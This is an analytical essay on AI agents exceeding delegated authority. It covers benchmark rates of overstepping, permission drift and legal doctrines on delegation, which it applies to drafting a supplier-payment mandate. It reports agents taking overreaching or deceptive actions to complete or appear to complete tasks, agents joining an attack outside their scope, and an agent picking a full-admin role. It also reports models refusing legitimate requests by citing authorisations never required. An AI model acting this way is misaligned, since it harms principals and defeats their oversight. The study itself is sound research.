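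The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across the 24 configurations, and GLM 5.3, which finished about 95 per cent of its tasks, overstepped most. For some models, the rate varied with the framework. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 per cent of runs in two frameworks and 18.9 per cent in the third, so a model's good record in one product may not carry over to another.

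Zhang and colleagues take the overall figure to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That seems too strong. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already gone wrong and includes some pressure towards the same mistake, so the rate in ordinary office work could be much lower. But the judge checked only for the acts on each task's list and would have missed any other excess. The benchmark is more informative about the conditions under which agents overstep than about the overall rate.

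One of its comparisons, which is directly relevant to standing mandates, used 87 pairs of tasks. One version of each task contained a malicious injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a document or web page to redirect the agent, and the other contained an ordinary work pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs with the injection and in 23.5 per cent with the ordinary pressure. The ordinary pressures include an approved procedure that takes longer than a shortcut, an urgent item next to the assigned one, a colleague without authority who calls the extra act reasonable, and an expired instruction that is still in the agent's memory. All of these could arise in a normal week at the wholesaler's office without any attacker, so defences against attackers will not help with them.

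Agents overstepped about as often when doing so caused direct harm as when it didn't. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, the rates were 17.9 per cent with harm and 20.8 per cent without it, a gap that may be due to chance. More reasoning made little difference overall, with rates of 19.3 per cent at the low setting and 19.1 per cent at the high one. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent will keep more closely to its mandate if it reasons for longer.

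Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for the rest. The agents chose whether to ask, so this difference doesn't show that making agents ask would cut overstepping by about a third. Whatever led an agent to ask, such as a cautious model or an instruction whose limits were easy to notice, may also have kept it within its authority. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for model, framework, reasoning setting and field, but that adjustment can't remove differences between tasks in the same field.

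The timing of the questions is another difficulty. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked a question, and in 214 of them it asked only after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Leaving those runs out would make asking look far more effective, but that would be unfair, because an agent that oversteps at its second step has had little chance to ask. The simulated user also replied every time and was instructed to refuse every forbidden act, while most busy people are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

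Each run also had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns, so the results are weak evidence about mandates that last for months. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives some reason to expect worse behavior over longer periods. Most of the models in that study did extremely well on short, single-turn tests, but many drifted from their goals under pressure from the material that builds up during a long task.

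The part of AuthorizationBench that most resembles a standing mandate is a set of 30 tasks, which the researchers ran three times in every configuration. At least one of the three runs overstepped in 24.3 per cent of the 720 combinations of task and configuration. If oversteps had occurred at random in about 19 per cent of runs, the rate in the full benchmark, that figure would have been about 47 per cent, so they evidently cluster in particular combinations. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar clustering in tasks that require several uses of tools. When a model exceeded its authorisation at least once in four runs of a task, it did so in 83 to 86 per cent of those runs on average. An agent that mishandles one supplier's change of bank account will therefore probably mishandle the next one too, but a principal who has found such a fault can test for it again.

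Agents seem to exceed their permissions mainly to complete their assigned tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks.

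An overstep can also create a lasting permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. Without the check, the role could have remained after the task ended, and the software would have allowed every later use of it.

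### Agents that know their limits

Agents may sometimes exceed their permissions without knowing it. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source systems that connect models to chat channels and tools. None gives the model a reliable identifier for the person issuing an instruction or a list of what that person may do, so the model has to guess both from the text.

One test of how agents handle authority uses 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, document and tool, but they differ in one fact about authority. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to forward a client's contact list. The memo's author is a verified colleague in the first half and an unverified outsider in the second, so the agent should send the list in the first and refuse in the second. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both halves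 right, so one that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

In April and May 2026, Siu and colleagues tested ten models, including predecessors of several in AuthorizationBench, on pairs of requests. To pass a pair, a model had to carry out the authorised request and refuse the unauthorised one. Without information about authority, the two requests looked identical to the models. They carried out both in 55 per cent of pairs and passed 5.8 per cent, which reflects only random variation. When the system labelled the source of each document and listed what the user could do, the pass rate rose to 49 per cent. The gain came from refusals of unauthorised requests, which rose from 40 to 86 per cent. The models completed only 61 to 63 per cent of authorised requests, with or without the extra information.

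Stating an agent's limits prevents much of the overstepping, but the effect varies by model. Even with limits stated, Grok 4.20 refused only 32 per cent of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98 to 100 per cent, but they completed at most 61 per cent of the requests they should have carried out, and one completed only 33 per cent.

These failures on authorised work resemble the Environmental Protection Agency's long denial that it could regulate greenhouse gases. In a sample of 500 such failures, the model refused in 22 per cent because the material was sensitive, without mentioning authority. In another 12 per cent, it said it lacked an authorisation that the system had never mentioned. Some of the rest occurred because the test cut the agent off after five turns. Software that blocked every unauthorised call would raise the pass rate only to 63 per cent, because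 it cannot make a model do permitted work. A user whose agent keeps refusing legitimate requests also has a motive to loosen the rules, although Siu and colleagues did not study whether users do this.

### People who loosen the rules

The most detailed figures on how people widen an agent's permissions come from Claude Code. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of its active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run shell commands without asking. Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

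Such a rule can cover just a single test command, but many are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter for a language such as Python. An agent that can run any Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs, so a rule allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as one allowing any shell command. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. Even in the second case, nearly a quarter of active users had given the agent almost free use of the shell. The permission checks were also off at the start of 25 per cent of interactive sessions.

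The people who wrote these rules presumably did so deliberately, but they were deciding whether to put up with more interruptions. Someone who lets an agent run Python without asking, in order to stop the prompts, has probably not considered whether the agent should be able to upload the customer database later, which the same rule permits.

Users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts they saw but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. Most of the commands they were asked to approve were probably harmless, which would explain much of the difference. But in an Anthropic experiment, most of the 1,053 paid testers also approved a plainly dangerous command.

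Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in making manual approval look bad. Counts of rules in settings files are less open to that bias than judgements about safety. The new check leaves the old rules in place and ignores the broadest ones while it runs, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

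Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

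That is plausible for programming, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. But interrupting an agent corrects one piece of work and leaves the permission in place for the next session, when the user may be paying less attention. Nobody is there to interrupt an always-on agent when it pays an invoice at three in the morning.

The rise may also partly reflect differences between users. The automatic-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code then required manual approval by default, and that some people were just adjusting it to their preferences.

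Users may also have good reasons to widen permissions. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. There is little reason to keep approving every step of work that nearly always turns out well. However, a broad rule also permits actions the agent has never tried, which its record doesn't cover.

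In companies, an administrator often widens an agent's permissions. In July 2026, Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent seems to need only to look at things. The work then expands to include fixing the problems the agent finds, so it needs permission to make changes. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended. Microsoft adds that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

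Microsoft sells software for managing access, and its account illustrates the problem without measuring how often it happens. Still, the same steps could plausibly happen at the wholesaler. To settle June's unmatched invoice, someone lets the agent read the warehouse system. In July, the agent finds a wrong stock count, and someone lets it correct stock records. By August, it can both record that goods have arrived and pay for them, two powers that a careful accountant would give to different people. Each permission was a sensible response to the problem at the time. Microsoft warns that an agent's access to email, files and other systems may look low-risk in each system but, when combined, allow actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

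Ding and colleagues surveyed always-on agents and found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them during use, letting them expire with age, or checking whether the authority for an action was still current.

### An old grant for new work

A grant of permissions can also become too wide without being changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a programming agent whose task moves from editing and testing code to deploying it. The model, its tools and its permissions stay the same, but a mistake can now reach every customer, when during testing it might have wasted ten minutes on one machine. If the user approved the whole session with testing in mind, the software may let the agent deploy even though nobody decided that it should.

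The agent can also change. Its supplier may replace the underlying model. The agent may save a sentence from an email as a standing rule, or pass part of the work to a helper the user has never assessed. Zhang and Zhang propose a rule for when a grant should survive such changes. They infer the danger from how these agents work and do not claim to have measured it.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 real failures between people and agents. It lists 44 of them, about 6 per cent, as overextension of delegated authority, in which a grant remained available after its original conditions had changed and nobody had renewed or narrowed it. In 28 of the 44, the agent used earlier access for later activities that the user had not delegated. The other 16 involved less autonomous systems, which disclosed material that the grant no longer covered or had never covered. Another 56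 failures came from gradual changes in behaviour, mostly because of what the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. Like the famous cases of drift in public agencies, these incidents illustrate how a grant can become outdated, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

An agent can also change gradually while passing every check on its individual acts. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes three simulations of 1,000 steps each, in which an agent's tools, its delegation to other agents or its context slowly shifted. None of the 3,000 steps broke a rule, but a measure of how far the agent had moved from its original behaviour kept growing. It reached 0.20 after 336 steps in the delegation scenario and after about 800 in the other two. The simulations show that an agent can drift far while obeying every rule, but the researchers built in the drift, so the results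 are not evidence that real agents drift at this rate, or at all.

### What agents ask for and what they get

Much less information is available about agents' requests for wider permissions. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 turns in Claude Code, which used Claude to sort the reasons the agent stopped work. The agent stopped to request missing credentials or access in 12 per cent of cases, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

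Agents evidently request access as a routine part of their work. But the analysis does not cover how many requests users granted, whether they granted access once or indefinitely, or whether the agent still had it a month later. The 97 per cent approval rate for permission prompts is not a substitute for this data, because the permission software generates those prompts and each usually concerns a single command. A request to handle a new class of payments is broader, and people may examine it more carefully, as they do plans.

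Nearly all these figures also come from programmers, who can test an agent's output before they rely on it. Software engineering made up almost half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public service in early 2026, and finance and most other fields a few per cent each. People who use agents to pay suppliers or answer customers may be more cautious about widening permissions, because mistakes cost them money, or less cautious, because they understand the permissions less well.

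METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would improve the evidence on overstepping, but they would not cover an agent that asks for a permission, gets it and stays within it, because none of those steps is an incident. Someone would have to follow the same agents for a year or more to learn whether their permissions are usually much wider in the twelfth month than in the first, and how much of the difference began with the agents' own requests. The records would need to include each request, who decided it, how long the permission lasted and whether the agent kept using it.

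## Writing the mandate: how specific the grant must be

Many of the broad permissions people give agents begin as quick wording for a narrow job. To notice when a mandate widens, a principal has to know its original limits, which depend on its text. American and European courts have worked for decades on how specific a grant of power must be, and an invented example helps show what their answers would mean for an agent.

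A furniture maker wants an agent to pay its suppliers, and the finance director issues the mandate on the company's behalf. The agent may pay invoices of up to €2,000 each from 40 approved suppliers, with a total limit of €30,000 a month, for six months. Someone at the company may later raise the limit per invoice to as much as €5,000, but anything higher requires a new mandate from the finance director. The agent may never change a supplier's bank details.

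She could have written instead: "Take care of supplier payments and keep our suppliers happy." Either version lets the agent pay a €900 bill for timber, but the vague one also gives it a decent argument for paying a €2,400 invoice, sending money to a new account when a supplier writes that it has changed banks, and continuing to pay in the seventh month. If its limits hold, the specific version puts at most €180,000 at risk over six months, while the vague one risks whatever is in the account.

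### What constitutions require

American courts ask whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle", a test the Supreme Court set out in 1928. The test is lenient, and only two statutes have ever failed it, both in 1935. One let the president ban the transport of petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so, and the other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for trade and industry nationwide. The Court has upheld powers to set "just and reasonable" rates and to regulate in the "public interest", because the rest of each statute gave those phrases some content.

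The most recent major application is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay. The statute sets no cap or rate and only instructs the FCC to collect what is "sufficient". Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that this power had no limit. The Court rejected the argument 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

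Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, looked for a general policy and boundaries, both clear enough for judges and the public to tell whether the agency has followed the law. She thought a number was neither necessary nor enough, since Congress could set a limit of $5 trillion on what the FCC collects without restraining it in practice. The statute's word "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed the instruction if he orders 500 boxes of pizza. The word sets a limit only when one knows what the money is for, and Kagan found that purpose in the statute's criteria for a subsidised service, which must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by most residential customers. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, would have required a tax rate or at least a cap.

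The furniture maker's vague mandate would do badly even under this lenient test. It has a policy of sorts but no boundary, so nobody could use it to decide whether a €10,000 goodwill payment was allowed. The specific mandate has plenty of numerical limits but does not yet state a purpose, so it would allow the agent to pay an approved supplier's invoice for €1,990 even if the goods never came.

The EU's rule is stricter on paper. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) lets the EU's legislature give the European Commission the power to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislature must decide the essential elements itself. The delegating law must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The legislature can also reserve the right to revoke the power, or to stop a particular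 measure by objecting within a set period. The European Parliament has asked for the four required items to be "expressly and meticulously defined", in a position reproduced on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

Duration is the item the American test lacks, but stating one does not guarantee that a power ends. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act gave the Commission power to amend parts of the Act for five years, renewed automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objected. The time they have to object to individual measures is also limited, though either body can extend it by three months under *Article 97*.

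The EU's Court of Justice has given some content to "essential", which sounds as vague as "intelligible", by looking at the kind of decision involved. In 2012, the court annulled rules on the surveillance of sea borders that the Council had adopted under a power in an earlier law. The rules gave border guards powers over people at sea, and the court held that the legislature had to decide this because it required political choices and affected fundamental rights. That reasoning doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. Chamon (2018), in *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU*, points out that a law may delegate too much, or a measure may go beyond a law that delegated properly. Similarly, a mandate may grant an agent too much, which only a better text can fix, or the agent may go beyond a mandate that was properly written.

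Under Article 80 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, a statute that authorises ministers to make regulations must specify the content, purpose and scope of the power. Each regulation must cite its legal basis, and a minister can pass the power on only if the statute allows it. The drafters had seen the German parliament hand its legislative power to Hitler's government in 1933. In 1951, the Federal Constitutional Court said that an authorisation is too vague if nobody can foresee in which cases the government will use it, for what purpose, and what the resulting regulations might contain.

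This foreseeability test is the most useful of them for a company because the drafter can try it before issuing the mandate. She can give the text and ten likely cases to a colleague who had no part in writing it, and ask what the agent may do in each. If the colleague has to guess, the agent will have to guess too. The test has limits even in Germany, where some statutes authorise ministers to implement European directives that the statutes describe only in the abstract. Lawyers disagree about whether these statutes are constitutional. The legislature can hardly specify the content of a regulation when nobody yet knows what the directive will require.

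### Powers that need plain words

A grant can be specific enough to be valid and still leave it unclear whether it includes some very large power. The clear statement rule, which American lawyers usually call the major questions doctrine, resolves that doubt against the delegate. Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* quotes Justice Scalia's 2014 version: "We expect Congress to speak clearly" if it wishes to give an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance.

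The Supreme Court first adopted that name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the EPA set emission limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had almost always taken this to mean measures that make a plant run more cleanly, but its 2015 Clean Power Plan also counted shifting the country's electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices accepted that the word "system" could be read that broadly but held that Congress had not clearly authorised the shift. In a U.S. Supreme Court (2026) opinion, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court had declined to read "best system of emission reduction" as a power to force a nationwide transition away from coal.

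Justice Barrett defended this way of reading in 2023 with an example. A parent leaves a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip fits the words, but few parents would think they had agreed to it. Barrett added that context could change the answer, for instance if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. An agent that was told to "keep our suppliers happy" and prepaid a supplier for a year's timber would be reading its instruction as the babysitter did.

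The rule's largest test came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 statute on economic emergencies lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, though the two words are 16 words apart in a long list. President Trump relied on them to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. He raised the rate on most Chinese goods twice in about a week, to 145 per cent. On 20 February 2026, the Court held six to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs at all.

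The six justices agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. The statute lists nine things the president may do, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and none of them concerns raising revenue. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. The government also argued that a tariff is milder than a ban, which the statute allows. The Court answered that a tariff differs in kind, because it takes money from domestic importers for the Treasury.

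Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the clear statement rule. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented, and Kavanaugh wrote that Congress had clearly authorised the tariffs and that the rule should not apply in foreign affairs, as E&E News reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The case therefore supports the rule less strongly than its result suggests. Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), finds no sign in Roberts's opinion that he would have decided differently without the rule, and expects the rule to matter less than it once seemed likely to.

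The case also supports stating limits alongside powers. Roberts compared the emergency statute with laws in which Congress had plainly granted tariff powers. One allows tariffs of at most 15 per cent for 150 days, and others set a cap of 50 per cent or require an investigation and public hearings first. It therefore seemed unlikely that Congress had granted an unlimited power in general words. A reader of the furniture maker's specific mandate can likewise reason that a finance director who limited each invoice to €2,000 probably did not mean the word "pay" to cover lending a supplier €20,000.

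### The objection that "major" has no definition

Critics of the clear statement rule say that nobody knows which questions are major, so judges can call a policy major when they dislike it. The figures Roberts gives are all large, but they do not establish where "major" begins. He mentions $430 billion in student loans, nearly $50 billion in a case about evictions, billions in compliance costs for power plants, and a projected $4 trillion from the tariffs. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the *California Law Review*, reports that nearly every justice gave a different answer about how clear the authorisation must be, what the exceptions are, and whether the Constitution requires the rule at all.

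The justices accuse one another of inconsistency. Gorsuch criticised his three liberal colleagues for reading statutes broadly on pollution and student loans but narrowly on tariffs. Levin calls this an odd criticism, since different statutes in different contexts can have different meanings. That is fair, but it also defends the dissenters, who all voted against the EPA's plan and loan forgiveness before voting for the tariffs. If context can explain every such pattern, it is hard to see what would count as evidence that a judge had simply chosen the outcome.

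Adler (2024), in *The Delegation Doctrine*, proposes a way to do without the missing definition. An agency must show that Congress gave it the power it claims, and the more expansive, unusual or unprecedented the claim, the stronger the evidence must be. Under this approach, a court does not need to separate major questions from minor ones, because the burden rises gradually. Adler's account explains well who should have to prove what, but it helps less with predictability, since a judge must still decide how unusual a claim is and how much proof is enough.

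A company can largely avoid the problem because the finance director can list in advance the acts she considers major, by kind as well as by sum. Congress cannot foresee every power an agency may one day claim, and it seldom goes back to amend a statute. Adler's sliding scale remains useful for whatever the director leaves out, because an agent that claims an unusual power should need much better support in the mandate's text than one that pays a routine bill a day early.

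A clear statement rule does more good if someone applies it before the agent acts. In the tariff case, the government had collected more than $200 billion by the time the Court ruled, and officials were still working out refunds months later.

### Does detail restrain?

The best-known studies of statutory detail examine when legislatures write detailed laws. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 major American laws from the decades after the Second World War, measuring how many provisions in each delegated authority and what constraints came with it. They found that Congress left less discretion when the president belonged to the other party. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), Huber and Shipan compared the length of laws on similar subjects, including health care for the poor in American states and labour law in parliamentary democracies. Laws tended to be longer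 when legislators disagreed with the executive, when they had the capacity to write longer laws, and when they lacked other means of control.

Politicians evidently behave as if detail restrains officials. This is some evidence that it does, since writing detailed laws takes effort and politicians have much to lose if they are wrong. But neither book tests this belief by comparing what officials later did under long and short laws. Length is also a crude measure, because extra pages can grant powers as well as limit them. Newer work has mostly improved the measurement. In 2021, for instance, Vannoni, Ash and Morelli replaced hand-coding with software that parses the sentences of American state laws and identifies who may or must do what. Researchers can study far more laws this way, but the method still measures the text and not officials' conduct.

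The FCC's fund is a rare case in which spending can be compared over time. Adjusted for inflation, carriers paid $7.4 billion in 1999 and $8.4 billion in 2024, an increase of about 14 per cent. Kagan took this as evidence that the statute's criteria had worked. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled. Kagan's starting year seems better, because some of the programmes were only beginning in 1998. Still, this is one fund, and the statute was not the only thing keeping its spending down. The figures show that spending can stay stable for a long time under limits set in words, but they don't show that the limits caused the stability.

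For AI agents, the evidence is more direct but narrower. Stating an agent's limits prevented much of the overstepping in the tests by Siu and colleagues, but they did not compare detailed mandates with vague ones. A researcher could easily do so by giving the same agents the furniture maker's two mandates and the same month of invoices. Until someone does, the main argument for detail in an agent's mandate is that other software and other people can check a specific limit even if the agent ignores it.

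### When circumstances change

Detail also has drawbacks, which usually appear later. Kagan remarked that if Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. Congress instead called it an "evolving level" of service and fixed the criteria, so that the FCC could change which services it subsidised while serving the same purpose and people.

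The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave a general account of this choice in 1992. A precise rule takes more effort to write than a general standard, because someone must work out the answers in advance, but less effort to apply, because no one has to work them out again in every case. Precision is therefore worth the effort where the same kind of case comes up often. The furniture maker's agent may handle 20 routine invoices a month, so a fixed limit soon saves more effort than it took to choose. A supplier goes bankrupt with the company's deposit in its account perhaps once in five years, so a rule for that is not worth drafting, and the mandate can leave it to a person.

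A limit that has become too low can also lead to a wider mandate. Suppose a regular timber order costs €1,900 when the mandate begins, and prices rise by 8 per cent in the third month. The invoice is now €2,052, which exceeds the €2,000 limit, so the agent has to stop. After a few such interruptions, somebody is likely to remove the limit altogether, much as users of Claude Code allow whole programming languages to stop the prompts. Because the mandate's ceiling is €5,000, the company can instead allow somewhat larger invoices without reopening the whole grant.

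The finance director could also write the limit as a formula, such as the agreed order price plus 10 per cent. A formula would need updating less often than a fixed sum, but it makes the agent's authority depend on the order records, so anyone who can edit an order can raise the limit. A fixed sum is still useful as a cap on what the formula allows.

### Drafting the furniture maker's mandate

Article 290, Article 80 and the American cases together suggest seven things a mandate should specify. In the invented example, the terms might read as follows.

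| Element | The furniture maker's mandate | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay genuine debts, on time and at the agreed price, for goods and services the company ordered and received | Only through substitutes, such as a matching delivery record |
| Permitted acts | Read invoices, match them to orders and deliveries, send bank transfers | Yes |
| Resources | The invoices mailbox, order and delivery records (reading only), one bank account, 40 named suppliers with their account numbers | Yes |
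| Amounts | €2,000 an invoice and €30,000 a month in total; ceiling of €5,000 an invoice | Yes, if one system keeps the monthly total |
| Duration | Six months, with a stated last day | Yes |
| Reserved powers | Changing bank details, adding suppliers, prepaying, lending, altering the mandate | Mostly |
| Silence | Any power not listed is withheld; the agent sets the invoice aside and asks the accounts office | Partly, because someone has to recognise the gap |

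The mandate should state its purpose first, because the purpose helps a reader interpret the terms that follow. "Sufficient" meant little in the FCC's statute until the reader knew what the money was for, and "invoice" is not much clearer until the reader knows that the company wants to pay only for things it received. But the purpose should not add powers. If the agent could do anything that helped to pay suppliers on time, the list of permitted acts would no longer limit it.

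For those acts, narrow verbs are safer. The tariff case depended on the meaning of "regulate", which covers much of what a government does, and "manage", "handle" and "take care of" are just as broad in an office. "Send a bank transfer" is better because both a clerk and a computer can recognise a bank transfer.

If the mandate refers to "approved suppliers" and the purchasing department keeps the list, the agent's authority grows every time someone in purchasing adds a name, though nobody will think of this as changing the mandate. Naming the 40 suppliers in the mandate avoids the problem, but the company then has to amend it formally whenever it finds a new supplier of screws. Including the suppliers' account numbers also puts any payment to an unlisted account outside the grant.

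The mandate needs a total that covers every copy and helper of the agent, and its limits on amounts need a unit that is hard to split. A supplier owed €3,800 can send two invoices for €1,900, sometimes for innocent reasons, so the finance director should define an invoice, for the purpose of the limit, as everything owed on one order. Since she has set no higher figure for the month, €30,000 is also the monthly spending limit, even if the company later allows the agent to pay invoices of €5,000.

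Reserved powers are this mandate's version of essential elements, and the amount of money an act involves is a poor guide to whether it should be reserved. Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing, so no spending limit would prevent it, yet it can divert every later payment to a thief. The same is true of giving another program access to the account. Acts belong on the reserved list if they change who receives money, who controls the agent or how the limits work. The ban on changing bank details is absolute, so the agent cannot gain that power under this mandate by asking for it.

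The clause covering acts the mandate does not mention needs the most care. Without it, someone could argue that a long list of limits allows everything it does not forbid, but too strict a clause would require the agent to get permission even for the wording of a payment reference. A workable clause lets the agent choose how to carry out the listed acts, in line with the narrow kind of implied authority, but does not authorize any other kind of act.

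Many drafters will want to add a power to do "anything else necessary to carry out this mandate". American statutes often contain similar clauses. In *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025), Hickman and Wildermuth separate these general or "housekeeping" powers from grants of authority over a specific matter, and propose that courts give agencies less latitude when they rely on the general powers. A company could go further and let such a clause cover only internal routines. The agent might decide to send payments on Thursdays and save that as a working rule. Rules the agent makes for itself may narrow its choices but never loosen a limit. Kagan allowed the FCC a similar power because the statute let it add principles only if they were consistent with those Congress had written.

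If the mandate doesn't address one invoice, that should not hold up the other 30. The agent sets the doubtful invoice aside and tells a particular person which clause seems to fall short and when the supplier expects payment. The agent could also be required to cite a clause for every ordinary payment, as German ministers must for their regulations. This would be almost no extra work for a program and would make later checking easier.

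The finance director can then apply the foreseeability test. A colleague who reads the text should be able to predict that the agent will hold an invoice for €2,400, refuse to update an account number and stop on the last day. The colleague may be less sure about a supplier that has merged with another and now bills under a new name. The mandate names suppliers and accounts, so the agent must hold that invoice too, even though the debt is real. If the director dislikes that result, she has found a gap while it is still easy to fix.

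### What machine-readable formats can express

Most of this mandate can be written in formats that software already understands. The most common is OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar application, for example, read a user's appointments without knowing her password. The application receives a token with one or more "scopes", short labels that the service defines, such as one for reading payments and another for making them. A plain label cannot specify an amount such as €2,000 or a list of 40 suppliers unless the service defines a separate label for every combination.

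Rich authorisation requests, a 2023 extension of OAuth, replace the label with a structured description. One example in the standard is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant at a specified account. Such a request could express nearly all of the furniture maker's permitted acts, resources and amounts. However, the standard leaves the meaning of many fields to each service. A monthly spending limit would work only if the bank had defined a field for it and added up the payments. Another bank might define the field differently or not at all.

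Google and more than 60 partners announced the Agent Payments Protocol for shopping agents in September 2025. It uses cryptographically signed documents, which it also calls mandates. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand. In the first published version, an intent mandate contained a description of what the customer wanted in ordinary language, and could also name merchants and products, require that purchases be refundable and set an expiry time. The signature is good evidence of what the customer asked for, but if she asked for shoes "smart enough for a wedding", it doesn't establish whether the pair the agent bought fits that description.

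*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, that services often lack information about the limits of the agents that use them. It proposes a delegation credential that extends OAuth and a related identity standard. The credential identifies the agent and the person it acts for, and states what the agent may do and in which context. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in a patient's record, but the agent cannot process video and misses a specialist's assessment. With information about this limit, the portal could have asked for a human review.

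South and colleagues also propose translating a user's ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. This makes the rules easier to write, but someone who understands the job still has to read the translation, because even a fluent translation can leave out a condition they thought was obvious.

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025), El Helou, Troiani and colleagues propose a token-issuing server that uses a language model to compare an agent's assigned task with the scopes it requests, and grants only those the task needs. No suitable test data existed, so they built a collection of tasks with appropriate and inappropriate requests. The matching showed promise but worked less well as tasks required more scopes, which is a serious drawback for a standing mandate that covers varied work. Even perfect matching would not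 stop an agent with the right permissions for paying suppliers from using them for a payment that served another purpose.

Purpose is hard to check in all these formats, because a "purpose" field only stores words. The furniture maker's bank can confirm that €1,850 went to an approved supplier's listed account and was within the monthly limit. To know whether the company owed the money, the bank would need the delivery record, and even that could be wrong, since a warehouse worker may have signed for 60 boards when 40 arrived.

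## Setting limits that the agent cannot move

In the furniture maker's mandate, the €2,000 limit on each invoice is an active permission, meaning it is in force now, and the ceiling is €5,000. The ceiling protects the company only if the agent cannot raise it or get around it by passing work to another agent. Courts have long had rules against both.

### What a delegate may not do

The Communications Act required the FCC to develop a fast and efficient national telephone network, but stated that nothing in the Act gave the FCC jurisdiction over charges or practices for service within a single state. The FCC still tried to make state regulators adopt its rules for depreciation (spreading the cost of equipment over its useful life). Depreciation made up 10 to 15 per cent of the revenue that telephone companies needed from in-state service. Supporters of the FCC argued that the states' methods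 recovered investment too slowly and would harm the whole network.

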